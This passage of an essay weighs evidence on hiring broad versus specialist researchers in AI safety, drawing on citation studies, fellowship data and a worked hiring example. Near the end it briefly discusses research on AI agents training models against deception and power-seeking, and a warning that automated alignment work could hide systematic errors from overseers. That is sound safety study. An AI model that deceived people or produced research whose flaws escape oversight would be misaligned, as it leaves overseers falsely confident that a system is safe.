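so the model expects scientists to combine things that are close together and well known. Suppose that there are only two dimensions and three equally popular journals. Journal A has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, B has 0.8 and 0.2, and C has 0.1 and 0.9. For A and B, the first part of the formula gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For A and C, it gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model therefore expects to see A with B about four times as often as A with C, and a paper that cites A and C is more surprising.

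Given one real combination of keywords and one random one, the model would rank the real one higher at least 95% of the time in all three datasets. For combinations of cited journals in physics, the figure was 88%. This is a fairly easy test, as Shi and Evans acknowledge, because most random combinations make little sense.

A hit here means a paper among the 10% most cited of its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising content were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and papers with the most surprising context were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that ranked highest on both were hits. The two scores were almost uncorrelated. For example, the paper that introduced a widely used program for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for surprising context but only the 15th for surprising content.

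Nobel-winning papers in medicine, by contrast, had surprising content but less surprising contexts than average. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees belong to disciplines and undervalue work that crosses between them. The extra citations may instead reflect a wider audience, as with interdisciplinary papers.

Expert opinions don't settle this. Shi and Evans found that biomedical experts were especially likely to tag papers with surprising contexts as "controversial". Bornmann and colleagues, using tags from the same service, found slightly fewer "controversial" tags on papers with unusual pairs of journals.

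To see where hits come from, Shi and Evans then scored the authors in three ways:

- Career novelty: how unusual a mix of journals a scientist has published in
- Team novelty: how unusual a mix the team's members bring together
- Expedition novelty: how far the journal that published the paper is from those where its authors usually publish

The chance of a hit rose gradually as the authors' careers and the mix of people on the team became more unusual, and much faster as expeditions became longer. Biomedical papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, which implies a hit rate of about 35%. The link was even stronger in physics but was not significant in patents. Long expeditions also went with more hits when neither the careers nor the team mix was unusual, so specialists from another field did well even without broad backgrounds.

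### Two different probabilities

Someone choosing whether to back a mover needs to know the chance that a mover succeeds. People often support the value of outsiders with a list of famous breakthroughs, such as the work of the physicists who helped to found molecular biology. Such a list is evidence about a different probability, the chance that a successful researcher is a mover.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 200 have just moved from a distant field and 800 have stayed in their own. Each writes one paper. Some papers become hits, and a few of the hits are also surprising because they combine knowledge in a way nobody in the field expected.

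| | Movers | Stayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Hits of any kind | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Surprising hits | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Movers do worse on average. Their chance of a hit is 6 in 200, or 3%, compared with 48 in 800, or 6%, for stayers. Yet movers wrote half of the surprising hits, although they make up only a fifth of the researchers. Written as conditional probabilities:

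- P(hit given mover) = 6 / 200 = 3%
- P(surprising hit given mover) = 4 / 200 = 2%
- P(mover given surprising hit) = 4 / 8 = 50%

Of the 200 movers, 196 wrote no surprising paper, and 194 had no hit at all. Someone who read only the eight surprising papers would miss this and might conclude that movers are an excellent bet.

The share of successes that come from researchers who changed fields depends on how many researchers changed fields. If 500 of 1,000 researchers had moved and everyone had the same 0.5% chance of writing a surprising hit, we would expect movers to write half of the hits, even though moving made no difference. A list of breakthroughs by movers therefore can't show whether moving helps unless we also know how many researchers moved.

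Movers can do worse on average and still produce a disproportionate share of successes only if the two claims are about different kinds of success. In the table, movers are half as likely as stayers to write a hit but four times as likely to write a surprising hit. If they were also less likely to write surprising hits, they would write fewer than 20% of them.

### Why the two studies still disagree

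The table shows how outsiders could make many surprising breakthroughs despite the pivot penalty, but it can't fully reconcile the findings of Hill's team with those of Shi and Evans. Both studies estimate the chance of a hit given the distance moved, and the figure of 3.5 covers all hits, surprising or not. In the invented population, movers have fewer hits than stayers, so something else must explain the difference between the two studies.

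Hill and colleagues measure distance by what researchers cite, while Shi and Evans measure it by where researchers publish. The next table shows how three papers by the same chemist would score.

| The chemist's paper | Pivot size | Expedition |
|---|---|---|
| Applies her usual chemistry to a question about the brain, cites mostly chemistry and appears in a neuroscience journal | Small | Long |
| Takes up neuroscience, cites mostly neuroscience and appears in a neuroscience journal | Large | Long |
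| Draws on neuroscience for a paper in her usual chemistry journal | Large | Short |

Both studies could be right if papers of the first kind do well and those of the second and third kinds do badly. Researchers would then benefit from taking their expertise to a new audience but suffer from leaving it behind. This probably explains only part of the difference. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite sources similar to the journal they are publishing in far more heavily than distant ones, so many expeditions probably look like the second paper and would also count as large pivots.

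The definition of a hit could also matter, because Hill and colleagues compare papers with others in the same field, whereas Shi and Evans compare them with all papers in the dataset from the same year. Authors who move into a highly cited field would therefore tend to do better on Shi and Evans's measure. Some long expeditions may also be specialists' papers in prestigious general journals, where papers are highly cited whatever field their authors come from.

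Peer review may also be stricter with outsiders, which would make their published papers look better than their average attempt. Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could study only papers that had passed review, and call for research on whether expeditions cause advances. Xiang and colleagues report that the pivot-penalty study also found that work further from a researcher's past was less likely to be published, so studies of published papers may overstate how well movers do.

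Of the two, the pivot penalty is the better guide to how a move affects a researcher's next papers, because the study behind it compares hits within fields, follows the same people over time and uses events outside their control. The expedition result is more useful as a sign that moving can go well under some conditions, and two other studies suggest what those conditions might be.

### When a leading scientist dies

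Outsiders might do badly because they lack knowledge, or because people already in the field make it hard to enter. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the second possibility in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by looking at what happened to fields after an eminent life scientist died early. The timing of such a death usually has nothing to do with how promising the field is, so it provides a natural experiment on the effect of losing a leader.

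An earlier version of the study covered the subfields of 452 scientists. After a scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, while the number of articles by other scientists rose by 8.6% on average. These additional articles drew on a different body of earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They were also more likely to come from people who had not worked in the subfield before.

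Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's living leader. Even after a leader died, outsiders entered only subfields where they could expect a less hostile reception. This is good evidence that barriers keep out some people who would have done valuable work, and that part of the penalty for moving may come from how the field treats newcomers rather than from the newcomers themselves.

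The study doesn't show that the typical outsider does well. It counts the articles that outsiders published, so it can't include people who tried to enter a subfield and failed. Outsiders also chose which subfields to enter, and probably chose those where they had something to offer.

### Open problem contests

Contests remove several barriers, since anyone can enter and judges don't know who wrote the solutions. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. The firms' own laboratories had failed to solve most of them. Outside scientists solved 49 of the 166, or about 30%.

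The researchers surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. Each respondent rated the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). After adjustment for effort and other factors, the odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each step away from the solver's own field, which implies a rise of about a fifth across the whole scale.

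Distance from the problem seems to have helped a little, but the evidence is weak. The effect was significant only at the 10% level, and weaker still when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. Respondents also judged their own distance, after submitting their solutions. Women had a larger advantage, which the researchers attribute to their position as outsiders to the scientific establishment, but only seven women in the sample had won.

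Solvers who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, although this result was also only marginally significant. More than 70% of winners based their solutions at least partly on existing ones, whether their own or someone else's. These results are consistent with specialists recognising that a method they already know would solve a problem in another field. In one case the researchers describe, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve a problem that a firm had treated as one of chemical engineering.

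The setting also favoured outsiders. If a firm's own chemists have spent years on a problem, the obvious chemical approaches have probably failed, which leaves more room for people with other expertise. The problems came with clear criteria for success, so solvers didn't need to know the field well enough to choose a good question. People also chose which problems to attempt. On average, about 240 people read the details of each problem and only ten submitted a solution, so most of those who had nothing to offer dropped out.

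Even with these advantages, only 59 of the 993 people who submitted solutions ever won. A firm that runs a contest can accept such odds because it pays only for solutions that work, so it doesn't have to pay the many distant solvers who fail.

### What reduces the penalty

One remedy is to pair a mover with someone who already knows the field. The most direct evidence for this comes from the PhD applications. The admission penalty for each unit of distance was 3.5 percentage points for applicants with no recommender in the target field and 0.9 points for those with one. The difference was not statistically significant with the main measure of distance, but it was with the two alternatives.

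Xiang and colleagues think such a letter reassures the committee that the applicant knows the new field and is committed to it. They cite earlier research in other areas that found ties to experts in the target field can reduce pivot penalties. But an applicant with a recommender in the field has often already taken courses or done research there, so the letter may matter less than the experience behind it. The result is also only about admission, so it doesn't show that such a contact helps movers finish a PhD or do better research.

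For established researchers, collaboration doesn't appear to be enough to remove the penalty for changing fields. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty persisted whether or not researchers worked with new co-authors, and whether or not they had funding. However, a new co-author is not necessarily an expert in the new field, so this doesn't cleanly test the effect of pairing a newcomer with someone who already works in it.

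## Hiring broad or narrow researchers in AI safety

Most AI safety organisations hire researchers who already know the work, because they have few senior people to train newcomers. This favours specialists, although many employers expect to need a different kind of researcher within two years. No published study appears to test whether broad or narrow researchers do better AI safety work, so employers must rely on evidence from other fields, which may not apply to AI safety.

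### How the field hires

In late 2025, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors, so these organisations look for people who can work almost independently from the start. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, and give less weight to publications and interviews.

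MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an established research agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage projects and help others do research. Employers mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work.

In earlier interviews, published in 2024, MATS found that the smallest technical organisations and the safety teams of large AI companies also wanted Iterators most. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff had more need of Amplifiers. MATS has not formally checked how well those findings predicted later hiring, so we don't know how much to trust employers' forecast about Connectors.

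A Connector can be a specialist. Someone can start a new agenda by joining two fields, or by knowing one field well enough to see what is wrong with it. In Kaplan and Vakili's study of nanotube patents, new topics tended to come from closely related knowledge, so specialists may start many new agendas. MATS's report recommends broader knowledge for researchers, but mainly knowledge of AI safety, such as forecasting and the economics of computing power.

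Governance employers want a more specific kind of breadth, which is an understanding of how government works. They told MATS that many technically strong candidates lack this and can't learn it from reading alone. A machine learning researcher who had spent two years in a government agency would be valuable to them for that experience. MATS did fewer interviews about governance, so this finding rests on a smaller sample.

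MATS's admissions process gives less credit for distant experience. *Are the composite weights right?*, an unsigned analysis, describes the process for the summer 2026 cohort, when about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places. For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, research skills made up half of the score. MATS multiplied that half by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched their chosen projects, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

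The analysis provides weak evidence for its claim that these multipliers are essentially optimal. It tested how well the total score predicted which of 480 applicants the mentors would rank, and they ranked only 65. No alternative multipliers predicted this noticeably better, but none of those tested was above 0.7 for distant experience, so the analysis did not test removing the discount. It also measured mentors' preferences instead of research results. If mentors undervalue distant experience, a discount will predict their choices well even if it excludes good researchers.

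### Fellowships and their results

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), formerly called PIBBSS, deliberately recruits from other sciences. Its three-month fellowship, still called PIBBSS, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory with AI safety mentors. After a summer programme in London, PIBBSS scheduled its first winter fellowship to begin in Cape Town in November 2026.

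In an account of its 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS wrote that it was sceptical of interdisciplinary work without a specific reason to think that a field could help. An employer could similarly ask which problem a candidate's knowledge would help solve.

In a review of its 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported that several researchers had moved into AI safety and that more senior fellows had produced more complete work. One mentor placed a fellow's paper at about the 70th percentile in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. That is a good result for a newcomer after three months, but well short of a breakthrough. PIBBSS was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group. Seniority may also matter more than the field a fellow comes from.

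MATS has published more figures, but they don't separate broad fellows from narrow ones. In a recruitment post for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows and said that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, though those who were doing well were probably more likely to reply. An unsigned analysis of the 123 responses gives inconsistent figures for the share who worked at safety organisations. The range is 50% to more than 80%, depending on the cohort, in its text, but 83% to 100% in its table.

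Another dataset, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 31 from PIBBSS. Eight of those 31 (26%) also did another fellowship, compared with an average of 21.5%. The difference could easily be chance because the numbers are so small. A second fellowship could mean that someone was doing well or that they had not found a job.

A programme could test whether breadth helps by recording how broad applicants' work was when they applied, then having reviewers who don't know the applicants' backgrounds rate their research several years later. Programmes already collect much of the information needed.

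### Studies of AI safety papers

Existing studies of the AI safety literature don't settle whether to hire broad or narrow researchers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) tracks the growth in publications since 2016 and maps which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. Many of the prominent terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The terms show what the papers are about, but not what their authors had worked on before.

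Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms, such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to label each author as working on safety, ethics or both, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

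That percentage may exaggerate the divide. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) reproduce it almost exactly if the calculation includes only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to leave out the authors who worked on both subjects, or to assign them to one side, even though they made up 51% of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also report that a few people connect the two communities, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when the pair shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the whole network.

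The study gives some evidence of a gap between the two communities. It does not test whether papers by authors from both are better or more useful than others, so it gives no evidence about what a researcher who bridges the gap would achieve. It also excludes preprints and does not cover links between AI safety and sciences such as biology.

### From highly cited papers to a useful hire

To use the general research on breadth in hiring, an employer has to assume that findings about papers apply to people, that findings about people apply to a particular candidate, that AI safety resembles the rest of science, and that citations reflect progress in reducing risk. The case for hiring broad researchers could fail if any of these assumptions is wrong.

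The success of papers that combine fields is not evidence for hiring generalists if specialists write most of the successful ones. Studies of generalists avoid this problem, but some of the scientists in them may have broadened their research because they were already successful.

Even if broad researchers do better on average, the broad candidate on a shortlist may not. Suppose that breadth and skill are unrelated among applicants, and that an employer shortlists anyone who is either very broad or very skilled. The broad people on the shortlist will be less skilled on average than the others, because some of them got there through breadth alone. A process like MATS's could have the opposite effect, because applicants with distant experience need higher scores elsewhere to get through. Before adding a bonus for breadth at the end, an employer should check whether earlier stages already favoured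 or penalised it.

In the research on disruption, differences between individuals seemed much larger than the effect of team size. If the effect of breadth is also small by comparison, an employer may learn much more from a work test than from a candidate's list of fields.

AI safety may also differ from the sciences in these studies. Results varied even among established fields, and the data often miss the conference papers and preprints in which much AI research appears. Because AI safety is young, it may have no settled core for papers to build on.

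These differences don't all favour specialists. A newcomer to a young field has less to learn, so moving into AI safety may be easier than moving into chemistry. But much of AI safety depends on machine learning, which has a large technical literature, so this advantage may apply mainly to new or conceptual problems.

Inferring reduced risk from citations is the hardest step to defend, and none of the studies of breadth measures harm avoided. A safety technique can collect many citations because it makes AI products more useful. Work that prevents an accident inside a company may never become public, and a good policy memo may have no citations. Interdisciplinary papers can also take longer to gain recognition, perhaps too long for citations to guide a field that changes every few months.

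Losses at each step compound quickly. If breadth raised the hit rate of papers by 50%, and each of the four steps halved that advantage, an advantage of about 3% would remain. These figures are illustrative, and the advantage could also grow or reverse at any step. The same uncertainty affects the evidence for specialists, which also comes mostly from citations and from other fields.

### The case for a specialist

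AI safety moves fast, which may favor specialists. In mathematics, specialists gained on generalists when Soviet results suddenly reached their areas. A specialist who knows an AI safety method can read a new paper about it and see which experiment to run next. Someone from another field might need months to reach that point, and the method could have changed by then.

Moving is also a disadvantage in itself, since researchers' papers tend to do worse the further they move from their earlier work. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and policy. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Most were probably not scientists, so this is only suggestive. Newcomers also need help from senior researchers, whose time was the scarcest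 resource for the employers MATS interviewed.

Specialists can still benefit from unusual combinations, because the papers most likely to become hits added only a few unusual sources to a conventional core. A group of specialists already knows the conventional core and can look for unusual sources through a seminar or a short collaboration with someone from another department. Hiring someone from that department might bring in more unfamiliar material than the group needs.

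The argument from pace would not hold if a new kind of AI model made the group's method obsolete. A seventh specialist may also think much like the other six. That would matter if the group were running out of ideas, but not if it had more good experiments planned than people to run them.

### The case for a broad hire

AI safety researchers disagree about which dangers are most likely and which methods will work on more capable systems. A group whose members all use one method depends entirely on that method working. Someone with a different background could notice an assumption the others share, or give the group another approach if the first one fails. MATS's report suggests that training people who set new agendas may help the field as a whole more than adding people to existing ones.

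Other sciences may also have methods that AI safety lacks. In the InnoCentive contests, outsiders sometimes solved problems that a firm's own scientists had failed to solve. A researcher who has used a method for ten years knows when its results are misleading, which is hard to learn from a textbook.

A broad researcher could also connect groups that rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability methods from safety research to check AI systems for bias. They also suggest using methods from ethics that involve affected people in design decisions to work out which human values an AI system should follow. Someone who understood both fields could judge whether such a transfer makes sense. The evidence on teams of broad inventors modestly supports this argument.

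A particular outsider may still not help, and most people who submitted solutions to the contests never won. Uncertainty about the right approach is a reason to try several, but an employer can't use it to choose between neuroscience, economics and law. The case for hiring an outsider is much stronger when a group's method has failed on a specific problem and the candidate can explain what they would try instead.

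### One opening in a group of six

Suppose six researchers use probes to detect deception in language models. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team has one opening and must choose between another expert on probes and a neuroscientist who has never worked on AI. The neuroscientist has spent ten years working out which brain signals cause behaviour and which merely accompany it. She is a specialist from another science, so the evidence on people who change fields is more relevant to her than the evidence on generalists.

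All the numbers in this example are invented. The probe expert runs two projects a year, each with a 60% chance of producing a solid result and a 1% chance of a large success. The neuroscientist spends a year learning, then runs two projects a year. Each of hers has a 40% chance of a solid result and a 2% chance of a large success.

Now suppose that two of the six members are neuroscientists. They help her learn in six months, but they have already introduced most of the ideas she would have brought, so her chance of a large success falls to 1.1% per project. The table shows the expected number of solid results and the chance of at least one large success.

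| Hire | Solid results in 18 months | Large success in 18 months | Solid results in 5 years | Large success in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe expert | 1.8 | 3.0% | 6.0 | 9.6% |
| Neuroscientist, joining six probe experts | 0.4 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 14.9% |
| Neuroscientist, joining a group with two neuroscientists | 0.8 | 2.2% | 3.6 | 9.5% |

If the group has 18 months of funding, it should choose the probe expert whatever its goal. Over five years, the probe expert is still the better choice for reliable output. The neuroscientist is better only if the group wants a large success and has no neuroscientists already.

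Over five years, she would produce on average 0.06 more large successes than the probe expert, but 2.8 fewer solid results. To justify hiring her, the group would need to value one large success as much as about 47 solid results, so preferring large successes isn't enough by itself. A funder supporting dozens of groups might reasonably accept that trade, but a small organisation that has to show results every year probably couldn't.

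The time she needs to overtake the probe expert depends on how long she spends learning (L) and how many times as likely her projects are to be large successes (r). If both run projects at the same rate once they start, she has the higher expected number of large successes when the time available is longer than

L × r / (r − 1)

If she spends one year learning and her projects are then twice as likely to succeed as the probe expert's, she overtakes the expert after two years. If they are only 1.25 times as likely, it takes five years, and if they are no more likely, she never catches up.

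We can't tell from the research whether r is above 1. Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations in the long run. If all her projects did that well, r would be about 1.57 and she would overtake the probe expert after about two years and nine months. But given the pivot penalty, a newcomer's projects could be less likely to become hits, which would put r below 1. The case for hiring her therefore depends on whether she has a specific, credible idea for something the group can't do now.

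The probe expert would also add more than the table shows if the group's six current members came from several sciences and only one of them really understood probes. The group might then have plenty of ideas but only one person who could run the experiments properly.

A paid trial of a few months would show how fast the neuroscientist learns, although some employers told MATS that three-month fellowships were too short to identify truly independent researchers. Large successes are too rare for a trial to show her chance of one. If the group needs only one technique from neuroscience, it could hire the probe expert and pay the neuroscientist to advise for a few weeks. Hiring her makes more sense if the group doesn't yet know which parts of her knowledge it will need.

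### How AI research tools change the choice

AI tools could make breadth either more or less valuable. A specialist can ask a language model to explain another field, and so has less need for a colleague who knows it. A newcomer can use a coding agent to run experiments that used to require an experienced engineer. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses how these agents are lowering the engineering barrier to AI research and starting to change the demand for Iterators. These effects are plausible, but studies have not measured how the tools change the value of a broad researcher.

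The closest evidence from published science concerns papers that use AI methods. Ding and colleagues compared about 700,000 such papers with 430,000 others and adjusted for field, year, team size and other factors. The table shows how much more likely the AI papers were to be in the top 10% for unusual pairs of cited sources and to introduce a phrase that later papers reused, both measures of novelty.

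| Use of AI | Unusual pairs of sources | New phrase |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | +16.1 percentage points | +5.0 percentage points |
| Applied an existing AI model | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Adapted AI to a problem in the field | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Developed core AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

The large increase in unusual pairs may be mostly mechanical, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. A biologist who uses an image-recognition program will cite both biology and computer science, even if the program only speeds up a routine task. Her reference list will look broad even though she has learned little about AI.

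Papers that adapted AI to a problem more often introduced new phrases, perhaps because adapting it required understanding both the model and the problem. If so, people who know both may become more valuable as simple applications become easy. But a biologist and a programmer could have written such a paper together, so the result doesn't show that one person needs both kinds of knowledge. The study also can't detect scientists who used a chatbot to come up with ideas, which may be the use that matters most here.

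Ding and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Hao and others, which found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but collectively studied a narrower range of topics. If AI tools draw everyone to the same problems, a researcher with different interests could be more useful. But this is conjecture, since neglected problems may be less important or harder to solve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on AI safety research itself. Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one kind of bad behaviour at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a small language model with it. It then saw how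 the model scored on three to five safety tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

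For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison strongly favoured the agents, which could learn from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 attempts, so luck would have raised it.

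Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, and agents that explored a wider range of methods did not get better scores. So more varied ideas showed no sign of leading to better results on problems with clear tests.

This is weaker evidence against broad hires than it may seem. All 28 researchers had already published on at least one of the problems, so the experiment didn't test ideas from people outside the field. The agents could also abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try. And the tests defined the problem in advance, whereas an employer might want a broad researcher to notice a problem that nobody has a test for.

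The agents tended to follow the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose only methods that a language model judged novel, the results on the main tests were as good or better. In a separate check with longer conversations, the novel method did much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy. This simple filter was enough to produce novel methods, so a group that wants more unusual ideas may not need to hire someone to supply them.

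The experiment has a clearer implication for routine work. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If agents can test variations of a known method this cheaply, an employer has less reason to hire another specialist for that work. Someone still has to choose the tests and check that good scores reflect what the tests are supposed to measure.

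Checking automated research may be harder than doing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are difficult to judge. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and people could become falsely confident that a system is safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of work.

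The employers MATS interviewed had already seen a version of this problem with AI-written code. Senior engineers noticed when the code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted it. That supports hiring for experience and judgement, but it doesn't show which kind of experience is best. The neuroscientist in the example might notice that an agent had mistaken a signal that accompanies deception for one that causes it, but she might also miss a software error that any of the probe experts would catch.

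AI tools could strengthen or weaken the case for choosing the neuroscientist in that example. Choosing her would lose the group 2.8 solid results over five years, but if AI agents made up three quarters of that loss, the group would lose only 0.7. A large success would then need to be worth about 12 solid results, instead of 47, to justify choosing her. But if the same tools let the probe experts learn what they need from neuroscience, her projects might be no more likely than theirs to become large successes, and the group would have little reason to choose her.
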